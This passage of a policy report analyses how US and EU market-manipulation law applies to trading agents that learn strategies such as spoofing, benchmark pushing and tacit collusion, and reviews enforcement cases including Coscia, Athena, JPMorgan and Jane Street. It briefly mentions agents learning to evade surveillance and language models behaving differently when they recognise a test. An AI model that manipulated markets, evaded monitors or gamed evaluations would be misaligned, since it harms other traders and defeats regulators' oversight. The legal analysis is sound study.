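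In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld penalties against two men whose brokerage had propped up a share price with genuine bids and purchases. It reasoned that Congress had made some trading illegal solely because of its purpose. Another appeals court took a narrower view that year in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt*. A lender could convert its loans into a company's shares at a discount to the market price, so it would receive more shares if the price fell, and it had sold the company's shares short. The court held that this was not manipulation unless the lender had also put false information into the market or created a false impression of supply and demand.

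The appeals court that covers New York has moved towards the broader view. In 1991 it overturned the conviction in *Mulheren* because there was too little evidence that the trader had bought shares only to move their price. It assumed, with misgivings, that doing so could be a crime. In *SEC v. Masri* (2007), a trial court in New York suggested asking whether the trader would have made the trade without the manipulative purpose. In *Set Capital v. Credit Suisse* (2021), the appeals court accepted that ordinary trades on the open market can be manipulation if the trader has manipulative intent.

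Courts that take the broader view and rely on purpose can punish a person for a real trade, but they may find no purpose when a trading agent makes the same trade. Courts that require deception may find no manipulation in either case.

### Misleading effects in European law

Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, bans market manipulation and attempts at it. Article 12 defines manipulation to include trades, orders and other behaviour that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that are likely to keep a price at an artificial level. This part of the definition doesn't mention intent.

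A trader accused under it can avoid liability by showing both a legitimate reason and compliance with a market practice that a regulator has formally accepted. When the CFTC was writing Rule 180.1, Senator Carl Levin asked the agency to make traders prove their innocence in a similar way. The CFTC instead left the burden of proof with the accuser.

Elsewhere in Article 12, spreading false information counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The same test applies to supplying false figures for a benchmark. "Ought to have known" is close to negligence, so a careless firm can break this rule without breaking Rule 10b-5.

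These rules mainly support fines and other regulatory penalties. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize serious manipulation when it is intentional. Unintended manipulation might therefore cost a firm a large fine without exposing anyone to prison. Azzutti (2024) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* that liability and enforcement remain too fragmented across the EU to deter misconduct by AI.

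### Duties on firms that trade by algorithm

A regulator can also act against a firm for poor controls without proving manipulation. EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent anyone from using their systems to break the Market Abuse Regulation. Detailed rules require them to test each algorithm before deployment and after substantial changes, keep the testing environment separate from live trading, be able to cancel all their orders at once, and monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation. The UK kept similar duties.

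These rules suit programs that stay the same between updates. If an agent keeps learning from live trades, its strategy can change substantially without anyone editing the code. A firm could comply more convincingly by freezing the agent between releases and testing each new version before releasing it.

US rules are less specific about testing. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have risk controls and supervise their staff. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. In 2011, a trade association of fuel sellers asked the CFTC to require logs and notices of significant code changes. The CFTC declined because the request was outside the scope of Rule 180.1, but said it might consider a failure of supervision when deciding whether someone had broken the rule.

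All these duties are easier to enforce against an established firm than against someone who runs a language-model agent at home.

### A market maker that learned to spoof

Suppose a market maker's algorithm learns to place a large buy order to help it sell, as Cartea and colleagues described. If the algorithm trades futures, the CFTC could consider a spoofing charge. According to the CFTC, a single order can be enough, even if part of it trades. But someone must have intended to cancel the order when placing it, and the algorithm's designers may have intended only to make markets.

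Some strategies might not legally be spoofing even if a person used them. Using figures for Amazon, Cartea and colleagues found that spoofing was optimal only where the algorithm was better off if its large order traded. A futures trader who copied that strategy would be glad to have the order filled, so prosecutors would struggle to prove that the trader intended to cancel it.

Under Rule 180.1, the CFTC could instead try to show that the firm used a deceptive device recklessly. A supervisor who ignores repeated alerts about large, short-lived orders may well be reckless, while one who has had no warning is probably negligent at worst. If the algorithm trades shares, the SEC has no separate ban on spoofing and must rely mainly on sections 9(a)(2) and 10(b).

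The case is easier to prove in the European Union, whose definition of manipulation specifically includes algorithmic orders that create a misleading signal about supply or demand. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to cancel the orders. The firm could argue that the signal was accurate because its algorithm's orders reflected real demand at that price. This defence is plausible for the Amazon strategy but would be weak for Byrd's agent, whose bids didn't reflect real demand for the shares.

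### A trader that moves a benchmark

The agent in the worked example on settlement prices buys shares at a loss to raise the payout on its firm's contracts. Section 9(a)(2) is a poor fit because the agent doesn't need other traders to follow it. Under section 10(b), much depends on whether the court requires deception. If it does, the purchases may be legal even if a person makes them. If the court relies on purpose instead, the SEC must find somebody who intended the purchases to raise the payout.

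US law is stricter if the agent trades futures or swaps during a closing period, because recklessness is then enough for a violation. The CFTC's definition of a closing period also includes the hours in which commodity trades determine a settlement price. A large effect on the settlement price doesn't prove an offence by itself. But a firm would have a weak defence if it gave an agent a large stake in that price, let it trade heavily at every close and never checked the results.

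The agent's losses on its purchases would be useful evidence. Economists at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, proposed defining manipulation as unusual trading meant to move a price in order to profit from other trades that depend on that price. In their view, trades that make no economic sense on their own put false information into the market. The CFTC declined to adopt the definition and said it would consider all the circumstances of each case.

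Article 12 covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, as well as trades that keep a price at an artificial level. Manipulation is hard to distinguish from hedging. A bank that has promised a client the closing price may need to buy a lot of shares near the close, and its purchases will move the price too. The bank can explain its purchases by pointing to the client's order, but the firm in the worked example has no explanation except the profit on its own contracts.

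People who lose money to market manipulation may never find out why. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, notes that in simulations of benchmark manipulation, the other traders gained from the manipulator's losing trades, so they had no reason to report the manipulation. The losers were people with contracts tied to the benchmark. Regulators therefore need to compare records from the market that sets the benchmark with records from the market for those contracts, and Azzutti lists the lack of cross-market supervision as a weakness of the EU system.

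### An agent that posts slanted commentary

Suppose an agent buys a company's shares, publishes every favourable fact about the company and no unfavourable ones, and then sells. In the US, Rule 10b-5 covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead because they leave something out. But the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate this part of the rule. "Sales rose by 10 per cent" may be a half-truth if it omits that the rise came from extra discounts, but it probably isn't one merely because it omits that a rival's product is better.

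The SEC would also have to prove scienter. Section 9(a)(4) sets a lower standard for false statements by people trading the security, who need only have had reasonable grounds to know that a statement was misleading. But they must also have made it to induce trades, and that purpose would again be hard to establish if the agent had learned on its own to write such posts.

Under the European Union's regulation, commentary doesn't have to be false to count as manipulation. It is manipulation to take a position in an investment, voice an opinion about it in the media without disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time, and then profit from the effect on its price. The agent's scheme fits this description almost exactly. A firm could avoid this charge by accurately disclosing its position in every post, but it could still be liable if the posts were misleading.

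US investment advisers must disclose similar conflicts to their clients, but many people who post about shares are not advisers. Rauterberg discusses a proposal to regulate financial influencers on social media, including by making them disclose conflicts. An agent that posts from hundreds of anonymous accounts would be much harder to regulate this way.

The media provision probably doesn't cover a private email to an analyst. Another part of Article 12 covers misleading information spread "by any other means", but only if the sender knew or ought to have known that it was misleading.

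### Who could be liable

If a person uses an agent to manipulate a market, using software is no defence. The CFTC says the same about a trader who uses a broker to carry out manipulative trades. According to the law firm Rahman Ravelli, an individual who wilfully manipulates securities can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine. The person's employer may be liable too. The company that supplied the model is a less likely target unless it knowingly helped.

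In the US, a firm's liability for tolerating manipulation that it could have found depends on what its employees knew. A developer might know that the agent cancels nearly all its large orders, while a trader knows that its profits come just before those cancellations, but neither knows enough to recognise spoofing. Some US courts allow prosecutors or investors to combine what different employees knew, while others require one person with a guilty mind. The CFTC declined to rule out combining knowledge because the possibility encourages firms to share information internally.

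In Europe, the firm can be liable for the misleading effect regardless of what its employees knew. Individuals who took part in the decision to carry out the activity can also be liable, subject to national law.

If an agent learns to manipulate despite reasonable precautions, a European firm can still face a penalty, but it may be impossible to identify an individual who took part in the decision. In the US, probably nobody has committed fraud. Traders who lost money would also find it hard to sue under section 9, because they can recover only from someone who wilfully took part.

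Language models could make scienter easier to prove. Unlike a Q-learning agent, a language-model agent may write "post a large bid, then cancel it" before it acts. This plan would be strong evidence against a supervisor who read it and let the agent continue, although the plan isn't a person's intention. If nobody read the plans, prosecutors could argue that this was reckless.

### Why tacit collusion may be legal

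In the collusion study by Dou and colleagues, speculators learned to trade less than they would have under competition. US competition law bans agreements that restrain trade, and EU law also bans "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Two agents that each learned to trade less without ever communicating may have done neither. Goldstein (2026) explains that regulators look for communication or intent because they believe people would struggle to collude without either. Learning agents need neither, so regulators may have to change their approach.

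Manipulation law doesn't clearly cover this behaviour either. A small order isn't a false signal, and no trader has a general duty to place a larger one. A European regulator could argue that collusion keeps the price at an artificial level. It would then have to estimate what the price would be under competition, which is difficult in a real market because no one knows exactly what the asset is worth.

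The bubbles in the later study are easier to challenge under European law. Article 12 treats orders that start or worsen a trend as a possible source of misleading signals, so a regulator could act against each firm for its own agent's purchases without proving that the agents had coordinated. A US regulator would still have to prove a guilty state of mind.

Agents that email one another about prices create a record that looks much more like an agreement. A court might also find an agreement between firms that knowingly delegate their trading to the same supplier because they expect its software to restrain competition.

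### How large the gap is

Rauterberg, who has worked on this subject with Michael Barr and Michael Wellman, argues that US manipulation law is a poor fit for agents that learn because it requires deliberate misconduct. Nobody told the agents in their benchmark simulations to manipulate anything. Rauterberg calls the problem serious and imminent, and cites earlier articles by Yesha Yadav and Gregory Scopino that raised similar concerns. In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), Yadav considers intent, recklessness, negligence and strict liability, and argues that automation undermines the usual system of liability.

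European scholars see a gap too. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that liability based on intent and causation may fail when nobody can explain an agent's strategy. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing scienter tests with a test of harm to the market. This would change regulatory penalties less than it seems, because the main definition of manipulation in Article 12 already leaves out intent. It would matter more in criminal law, where people could go to prison for manipulation they neither intended nor knew about.

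The opposing view is that existing law is enough if regulators use all of it. Recklessness standards cover firms that ignore obvious warnings, supervision duties cover firms with poor controls, and the European definition covers misleading effects. Rauterberg's statement that the law requires deliberate misconduct also understates how much conduct recklessness covers. The fuel sellers' association supported a recklessness standard in Rule 180.1 partly because it would make users of automated trading systems more careful.

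As more studies show that agents can learn to manipulate, firms will find it harder to claim they could not have foreseen it. But a firm can know that some agents spoof without knowing that its own agent does. A firm that runs a few sensible tests and finds nothing is unlikely to be reckless, even if better tests would have found the problem.

The CFTC's recklessness standard may be open to legal challenge. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that the wording of Rule 180.1 could lead courts to misapply the scienter requirement, and Willkie (2019) notes that several agencies' rules depart from the statutes they implement. Since 2024, US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so such challenges are more likely to succeed.

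On balance, manipulation law has a gap when software makes the decision, but the strongest claims about its size are exaggerated. The gap is widest in the US, when an agent makes real trades and nobody at the firm has had a clear warning. After a warning, continuing to run the agent may well be reckless. In Europe, the bigger problems are detecting manipulation and proving that a signal was misleading.

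US officials are paying attention to this gap in the law but have not closed it. In a summary of an April 2026 article by its lawyers, Ropes & Gray mentions the CFTC's new Innovation Task Force and remarks by SEC chairman Paul Atkins on the technological abuse of markets. It advises firms to document what they intend their trading tools to do and to audit the tools regularly.

### Strict liability, outcomes and tests

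Under strict liability, a firm would be responsible for manipulation by its agent regardless of what anyone at the firm intended or knew. The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, came close to this. It would have removed the scienter requirement from securities violations involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. As Rauterberg points out, this exception makes the bill's standard essentially one of negligence. Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025.

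Removing scienter could greatly strengthen deterrence. In 2010 Congress set the maximum civil penalty for each manipulation of futures or swaps at $1 million or three times the gain, whichever is larger. Suppose a regulator detects half of all manipulations but can prove scienter in only one in five of the cases it detects. The chance of a penalty is then 10 per cent. A manipulation that earns $500,000 risks a $1.5 million penalty, but the expected penalty is only $150,000. If the regulator didn't need to prove scienter, the expected penalty would be $750,000, and the manipulation would no longer pay. (This leaves out later inflation adjustments, repayment of profits, legal costs and damage to the firm's reputation.)

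The penalty influences the agent only through the firm. An agent rewarded for trading profit will not learn to avoid a fine imposed three years later unless its developers include that risk in its reward.

The Cato Institute objects that the bill would bypass the Supreme Court's requirement of intent in private fraud suits, and argues against making AI providers liable for their users' violations. Removing scienter is also difficult because intent is part of the definition of some offences. Only the intent to cancel distinguishes a spoof from the orders that honest market makers routinely cancel. Congress would therefore also need to define the forbidden effect, as the EU does.

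Brunnermeier's proposal to hold firms liable for outcomes has a similar difficulty. It works best where regulators can measure the harm, such as when an agent moves a settlement price and its firm collects on contracts tied to that price. It is much less practical for tacit collusion, because regulators would not know what the agents would have earned under competition. If the collusion comes from a learning bias, it is also unclear what the firm should have done differently, other than make its agent trade more.

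A duty to test agents for manipulation avoids some of these problems because a regulator can check compliance before anyone loses money. Suitable tests are becoming available. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), whose code is public, evaluates compliance controls for autonomous trading agents. One of its experiments used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as the traders. Regulators could also require the test suggested by the spoofing simulations, which compares an agent's profit in markets with and without traders who read the order book.

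Under a recklessness standard, a firm that finds spoofing in a test and deploys the agent anyway creates evidence against itself. A firm that never tests may be able to plead ignorance, so the standard can discourage testing. A duty to test, keep the results and show them to the regulator removes much of the advantage of not testing.

The duty would work best if penalties depended on how seriously a firm took it. According to The Regulatory Review, Tom Lin proposes a system in which aggravating factors increase a firm's culpability and a strong compliance programme reduces it. Rauterberg expects securities law in general to move in this direction, with more rules that prevent harm, lighter sanctions and less emphasis on intent.

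Regulators should not treat a passed test as a complete defence. An agent can learn to avoid a particular detector, and a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. A reasonable compromise would be to make every firm, even one that tested properly, give up any profit from its agent's manipulation, and to reserve larger penalties for firms that tested badly or ignored the results.

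## Enforcement cases against automated trading

In October 2014, US authorities brought two of their first manipulation cases against high-speed traders. A grand jury indicted the futures trader Michael Coscia for spoofing, and two weeks later the SEC penalised a New York firm, Athena Capital Research, for manipulating closing prices. Coscia's software and Athena's emails showed what each was trying to do. Such records also mattered in later cases, but a trading agent that learned to manipulate markets on its own would leave far fewer.

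### Athena and the closing auction

Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction at 4 p.m. Ten minutes beforehand, it starts announcing which shares have more orders to buy at the close than to sell, or the reverse. Traders can then offer to fill the gap. Nasdaq runs the auction at a price close to that of the last ordinary trade (Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014, *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*).

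If buyers wanted 10,000 more shares than sellers were offering, Athena would promise to sell 10,000 shares in the closing auction and buy the same number in ordinary trading beforehand. This is legitimate and helps the market by filling the gap. But according to the SEC (2014), an Athena algorithm called Gravy made a large number of trades in the final two seconds, which moved the price just before the auction.

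For example, with invented figures, Athena might buy 4,000 shares at $20.00, then 6,000 more in the last two seconds at an average of $20.02, leaving the price at $20.04. It would then sell all 10,000 in the auction at $20.04 and make $280. Its selling didn't push the price back down because it had arranged in advance to sell at the auction price, which its purchases then raised.

From June to December 2009, Athena's trades made up more than 70 per cent of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in the seconds before the close. Athena used other algorithms to give its auction orders priority over other traders' orders, so more than 98 per cent of Athena's auction orders were at least partly filled. This made heavy trading before the auction safer, because an unfilled auction order could have left Athena holding unwanted shares overnight.

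The emails were the main evidence of intent. Athena's staff wrote of "owning the game". According to the Fordham Journal of Corporate & Financial Law, a manager asked colleagues in a message to run Gravy "with enough size" when it was operating at 25 per cent accumulation (Athena's word for building up the offsetting position). The next day it operated at 60 per cent. When Nasdaq sent the firm an automated alert about possible manipulation, the chief technology officer forwarded it with the comment "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose."

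Athena, which managed about $40 million, paid a $1 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not say in its announcement how much Athena had profited. Because the firm settled, no court had to decide whether its purchases, which were real trades with its own money, counted as manipulation.

A learning agent could easily make Athena's change from 25 to 60 per cent by itself. If one of its settings controlled how much to trade in the last two seconds, and its reward was the day's profit, it would raise that setting because doing so increased profit, which is also why Athena's managers raised it. Nasdaq's alert would still go off, but the SEC would have no email showing that anyone wanted to move the price.

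### Coscia's two programs

In 2011, Michael Coscia repeatedly placed a small order that he wanted to trade and much larger orders on the other side of the book that he did not want to trade. He did this tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks, according to *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Judge Ripple, 2017). He made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each of his more than 450,000 large orders.

Other trading firms bore the losses. A witness from Citadel said his firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from Teza Technologies reported losing $10,000 in an hour. The founder of XTX Markets said his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". A firm could easily mistake either of the first two losses for ordinary bad luck.

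Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have accepted them while they were in the order book. He also pointed out that high-speed traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The prosecution therefore had to show that his cancellations were different, and exchange records made this fairly easy.

| Measure | Coscia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that traded, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% of large orders | 35.61% of his small orders |
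| Orders that traded, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% of large orders | About 52% of his small orders |
| Large orders open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% for other high-speed traders |
| Average order size as a share of average trade size | 1,592% | 91% to 264% for other traders |

The director of compliance at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly the same size and cancel them at a single rate. Coscia was the only trader his team had examined in that period who canceled large orders at a completely different rate from small ones.

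The rest of the evidence came from the programs. Jeremiah Park, the programmer Coscia hired, testified that Coscia asked for software that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded in full. It also cancelled them if someone began to accept one, which is hard to explain if Coscia wanted them to trade.

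A jury convicted him in 2015, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in 2017. It distinguished his orders from legitimate ones that traders cancel when circumstances change, because he had meant to cancel his from the start. It said that no single piece of evidence necessarily proves spoofing, and relied on the evidence as a whole.

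If an agent like Byrd's had placed the same orders, prosecutors would still have every figure in the table. But they would have no testimony like Park's, because nobody would have asked for a decoy, and no written rule for cancelling orders. They could test how the agent responds when someone starts to accept a large order, but this would show only what the strategy does, not what anyone intended.

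Coscia told the CFTC that he had watched the screen for years and noticed that more trading took place when one side of the order book was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues measured the same pattern in Nasdaq data and proved that it can make spoofing the best strategy for a market maker. An algorithm could learn the pattern much faster than Coscia did, from a few months of data.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017) describes two other early prosecutions. Navinder Sarao, a British trader whom prosecutors accused of contributing to the "flash crash" of US shares in 2010, also used a program designed to spoof. Aleksandr Milrud, a Canadian, recruited traders overseas to place and cancel the orders for him.

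### JPMorgan, where people fooled the algorithms

Traders at JPMorgan spoofed for eight years, entering most of the orders on an electronic exchange by hand. Some of those they deceived were trading programs. Fortune (2020) quotes a 2012 chat in which one of the traders credited his success to "a little razzle dazzle to juke the algos".

In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted to tens of thousands of unlawful trading sequences in precious metals futures and thousands in US government debt. The traders often used a standard exchange feature to hide most of the order they wanted filled, while leaving their deceptive orders fully visible.

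In November 2009, for example, a trader offered to sell 50 gold contracts at $1,147.60. He had sold only 15 after four minutes. He then placed twelve bids for a total of 600 contracts at slightly lower prices, and within about four seconds he had sold 34 of the remaining 35. He cancelled all twelve bids about two seconds later.

Two traders who came from Bear Stearns, a bank that JPMorgan bought in 2008, had introduced this method of splitting the deception across many orders. It was harder to detect than the single huge order that some JPMorgan traders had used before, and other traders at JPMorgan copied it. A method like this could pass between trading programs in the same way if a firm trained new agents on the records of its most profitable ones.

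JPMorgan's traders also manipulated a benchmark. The bank had sold a contract that would cost it $5 million unless the official London gold price was above $760 on 19 November 2008. The day before, the head of the precious metals desk emailed his team about a possible "$5mm windfall". Shortly before the official price was set, another trader pushed the price of gold up with a series of buy orders, some of them deceptive. The official price was $762, so the bank paid nothing.

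There was plenty of evidence of intent. In January 2012 the head of the desk, Michael Nowak, described placing huge bids and cancelling them as "totally not allowed". A week later, he placed eleven deceptive bids for gold. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, colleagues testified at the trials of three former traders that the defendants had taught them to spoof and became angry when somebody accepted a spoof order. Before a compliance review, one defendant had coached a witness to say that they had intended to trade every order.

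Of these cases, this one best illustrates a firm tolerating manipulation it could have found. The CFTC (2020) found that the bank failed to stop the spoofing despite internal surveillance alerts, inquiries from the exchange and the CFTC, and a complaint from one of its own traders. Some of the bank's answers also misled the CFTC early in the investigation.

JPMorgan agreed to pay $920.2 million:

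- a penalty of $436.4 million
- $172.0 million in unlawful gains
- $311.7 million to compensate the traders it had harmed

On these figures, JPMorgan gained 55 cents for every dollar that others lost. The real ratio may have been lower, because investigators count only the losses they can attribute to particular orders. In Byrd's simulation, the spoofing agent gained about one cent for every dollar that the fast traders lost.

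Juries convicted all three traders, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in August 2025. Quinn Emanuel criticises the ruling, arguing that anyone could have accepted a spoof order and got a binding trade, and that the people who traded with the defendants got exactly what they had agreed to buy or sell. The court reasoned that the defendants had nonetheless misrepresented their intention to trade.

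After an earlier guilty plea over currency trading, the bank greatly expanded its controls. By 2020 it was screening about 100 million electronic messages a month and had three kinds of alert for spoofing. Only the alerts would help much in detecting spoofing by a trading agent that doesn't send messages.

### Jane Street and India's index options

The largest recent case is still undecided. In an interim order on 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating share indexes. It temporarily barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) in alleged unlawful gains (Fortune, 2025). That is about 11 per cent of the 432.9 billion rupees that Jane Street made from Indian index options between January 2023 and March 2025, according to The Week's *Sebi bans Jane Street entities for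 alleged expiry-day index manipulation* (2025).

The accusations concern Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, and the broader Nifty index. Options on an index pay out according to its level on the day they expire. SEBI examined 18 expiry days and alleged that Jane Street had used two strategies, summarised in SCC Online's *SEBI restrains JS Group from accessing securities market; prohibits buying/selling/dealing in Securities*.

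SEBI said Jane Street used the first strategy on 15 of the 18 days. On 17 January 2024, the firm allegedly bought more than 43.7 billion rupees (roughly $500 million) of bank shares and futures in the first half of the session, then aggressively sold the shares later in the day, LatestLY reported. In SEBI's account, the purchases propped up the index while the firm built a much larger options position that would profit when the index fell. SEBI did not subtract the losses on the share trades when it calculated the firm's gains.

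The second alleged strategy was a longer version of Athena's, with large trades towards the end of an expiry day, when the closing level determines what the options pay. Informist's *SEBI bars Jane Street entities from securities market on index manipulation* reports at least six occasions. Three of them were in May 2025, after the period SEBI had set out to examine. The contents page of SEBI's *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* lists a section on the firm's disregard for "regulatory caution".

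SEBI began investigating Jane Street after press reports in April 2024 about a legal dispute over the firm's proprietary strategies in India, not after a surveillance alert. The case might not exist if the firm had kept the dispute out of the news.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as index arbitrage. When option prices imply a higher index than share prices do, an arbitrageur can buy the shares and take the opposite position in options until the gap closes. Like the alleged manipulation, this involves buying shares and betting against the index on the same day, and the arbitrageur may lose money on one side while gaining on the other. According to an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute, the case blurs the line between aggressive arbitrage and manipulation.

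The relative size of the share and options positions can help distinguish arbitrage from manipulation. In arbitrage, the two should roughly offset each other. If the options position is several times larger, as SEBI alleges, most of it is a bet on the index, and the firm gains when its own share trades move the index in the direction it bet on. This is strong evidence of a motive, but it isn't conclusive, because a trader can have an independent reason for holding the extra options.

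The dispute in 2026 was mainly about documents. SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) explains that most of the order's restrictions would end once Jane Street put the disputed sum in escrow. Jane Street then complained to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2025 that SEBI was withholding material the firm needed for its defence.

A year later, Jane Street told the tribunal that surveillance reports by the National Stock Exchange and SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI replied in October that the firm was requesting an "absurd" amount of data to delay the investigation (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data*, 2026). On 9 December 2026, the tribunal ordered SEBI to share some of the additional documents (Business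 Today, *Jane Street gets partial relief*, 2026). Seventeen months after the interim order, there was still no final ruling on whether the firm had manipulated the market.

SEBI's case, as reported, relies mainly on the size and timing of the trades, so it resembles the case a regulator would have against an agent that had learned such a strategy. An agent rewarded for its combined profit on shares and options could learn the alleged pattern, and its owners could sincerely call the result arbitrage.

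### Crypto bots that traded with themselves

In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Boston charged 18 people and companies over cryptocurrency manipulation. The defendants included Gotbit, ZM Quant and CLS Global, which called themselves market makers. Prosecutors alleged that the firms sold fake trading volume to the creators of new tokens. Their bots produced it by wash trading between accounts under common control. Heavy trading makes a token look popular and makes it easier to list on an exchange, and its creators can then sell their holdings to the people it attracts.

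The FBI caught the firms by creating a company and a token, NexFundAI, and hiring them as market makers for the token. This produced unusually direct evidence of intent, because the firms had to explain their services to undercover agents. An employee of CLS Global told the agents that CLS Global's algorithm traded with itself from many wallets so that the activity would be hard to see.

CLS Global pleaded guilty and paid about $428,000. Gotbit and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, also pleaded guilty. Andriunin was sentenced to eight months in prison, and about $23 million in cryptocurrency was forfeited.

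A short program with two accounts can run this scheme without a learning agent. AI could let more people run such schemes and make the bots' trading look more natural. An agent rewarded for trading volume might also discover wash trading by itself, because trading between its own accounts is the cheapest way to produce volume.

### Why the record says little about learned manipulation

The authorities did not allege in any of these five cases that software had devised a manipulation that no person had designed. Athena, Coscia and the crypto firms built or ran programs to manipulate markets, and JPMorgan's traders mostly placed their orders by hand. Jane Street disputes that any manipulation took place. The cases are good evidence that the methods work in real markets, including on sophisticated firms such as Citadel, but much weaker evidence of how often people use them, because a case is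 brought only if somebody detects the manipulation and decides to act.

The number of prosecutions depends on two unknowns:

share of closing prices prosecuted = share manipulated × chance of prosecution if manipulated

Very different rates of manipulation can produce the same number of enforcement cases. Suppose regulators prosecute manipulation of 10 in every 100,000 closing prices. This would happen if 1 per cent of prices were manipulated and regulators prosecuted one manipulation in a hundred, or if 0.02 per cent were manipulated and they prosecuted half.

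Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš tried to separate how often manipulation happens from how often it is detected in a 2014 article in the *Review of Finance*, using prosecuted cases of closing-price manipulation. They estimated both rates together, using features of the shares and regulators that affect manipulation and detection differently. They concluded that people manipulate about 1 per cent of closing prices, and that regulators detect and prosecute only a small fraction of this manipulation. It was most likely in shares that had medium to low liquidity and that some investors knew much more about than others, and much of it happened at the end of a month or quarter.

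If 1 per cent of closing prices were manipulated, a market with 2,000 listed stocks and 250 trading days a year would have 5,000 manipulated closing prices a year. A few automated traders could account for a large part of that total, since Athena's algorithm alone affected tens of thousands of closing prices in six months.

The estimate of undetected manipulation is based partly on prosecuted cases, so it may miss methods that leave different traces. It also covers closing prices in share markets some years ago, and the figure could be quite different for spoofing or cryptocurrencies today.

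The way cases come to light also affects which kinds of manipulation appear in the record. Coscia's large orders almost never traded, so they were easy to pick out. A spoofer who let 10 per cent of such orders trade would have looked much more like other traders. JPMorgan's traders discussed their methods in chats that the bank stored, and Jane Street's strategies attracted attention because of a legal dispute. Undetected manipulation is probably less extreme and less often discussed in writing.

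A learning agent writes no chats unless it runs on a language model, and training against a surveillance system can teach it to make its trading look ordinary, as Wang and Wellman found with their spoofing agent. A firm that noticed its agent manipulating a market might retrain it and treat the episode as a software fault. The absence of learning agents from these five cases is therefore only weak evidence that they haven't manipulated real markets.

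Delay further weakens the evidence. The SEC charged Athena almost five years after the trading ended, and prosecutors indicted Coscia three years after his. JPMorgan settled four years after its spoofing stopped and twelve years after it began. Carberry and colleagues suggest that the Athena case may have taken so long because high-speed trading produces so much data that investigations are slow, or because the SEC had only recently turned its attention to such firms. At the same pace, manipulation by an agent deployed in 2026 might not appear in a public order until around 2030.

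## What financial firms deploy and what their incentives reward

By late 2026 most large financial firms used AI agents, but very few let them trade on their own authority. Profit incentives largely determine how long firms will stay this cautious and whether their caution will prevent manipulation.

### How much autonomy firms allow

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The 196 respondents included banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed a longer version with questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports what those 105 firms said. Firms could give more than one answer.

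| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. No more than 9 per cent of firms expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or making payments. Most of the agents in use helped with office tasks or wrote code.

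The sample includes insurers and other firms that do little trading, so the share among trading firms could be higher. But other reports have similar findings. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, large hedge funds are using more AI in research and operations. Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the capital-markets firms had generative AI in production.

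Traders told Risk.net that agents were far from replacing them, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in believing this, but their employers' current policies support their view.

These surveys and interviews are mainly about language-model agents. Software that chooses and carries out trades is much older, and a firm might not count its market-making program as an AI agent when answering a survey. Some of this software already learns by trial and error. In 2017 JPMorgan introduced LOXM, which had learned from real and simulated trades to carry out clients' share orders at good prices. Royal Bank of Canada followed in 2020 with Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning for the same job. Neither program decides what to buy. But a program rewarded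 for buying at low prices could increase its reward by placing large sell orders and cancelling them before they are filled, so a narrow task doesn't rule out spoofing.

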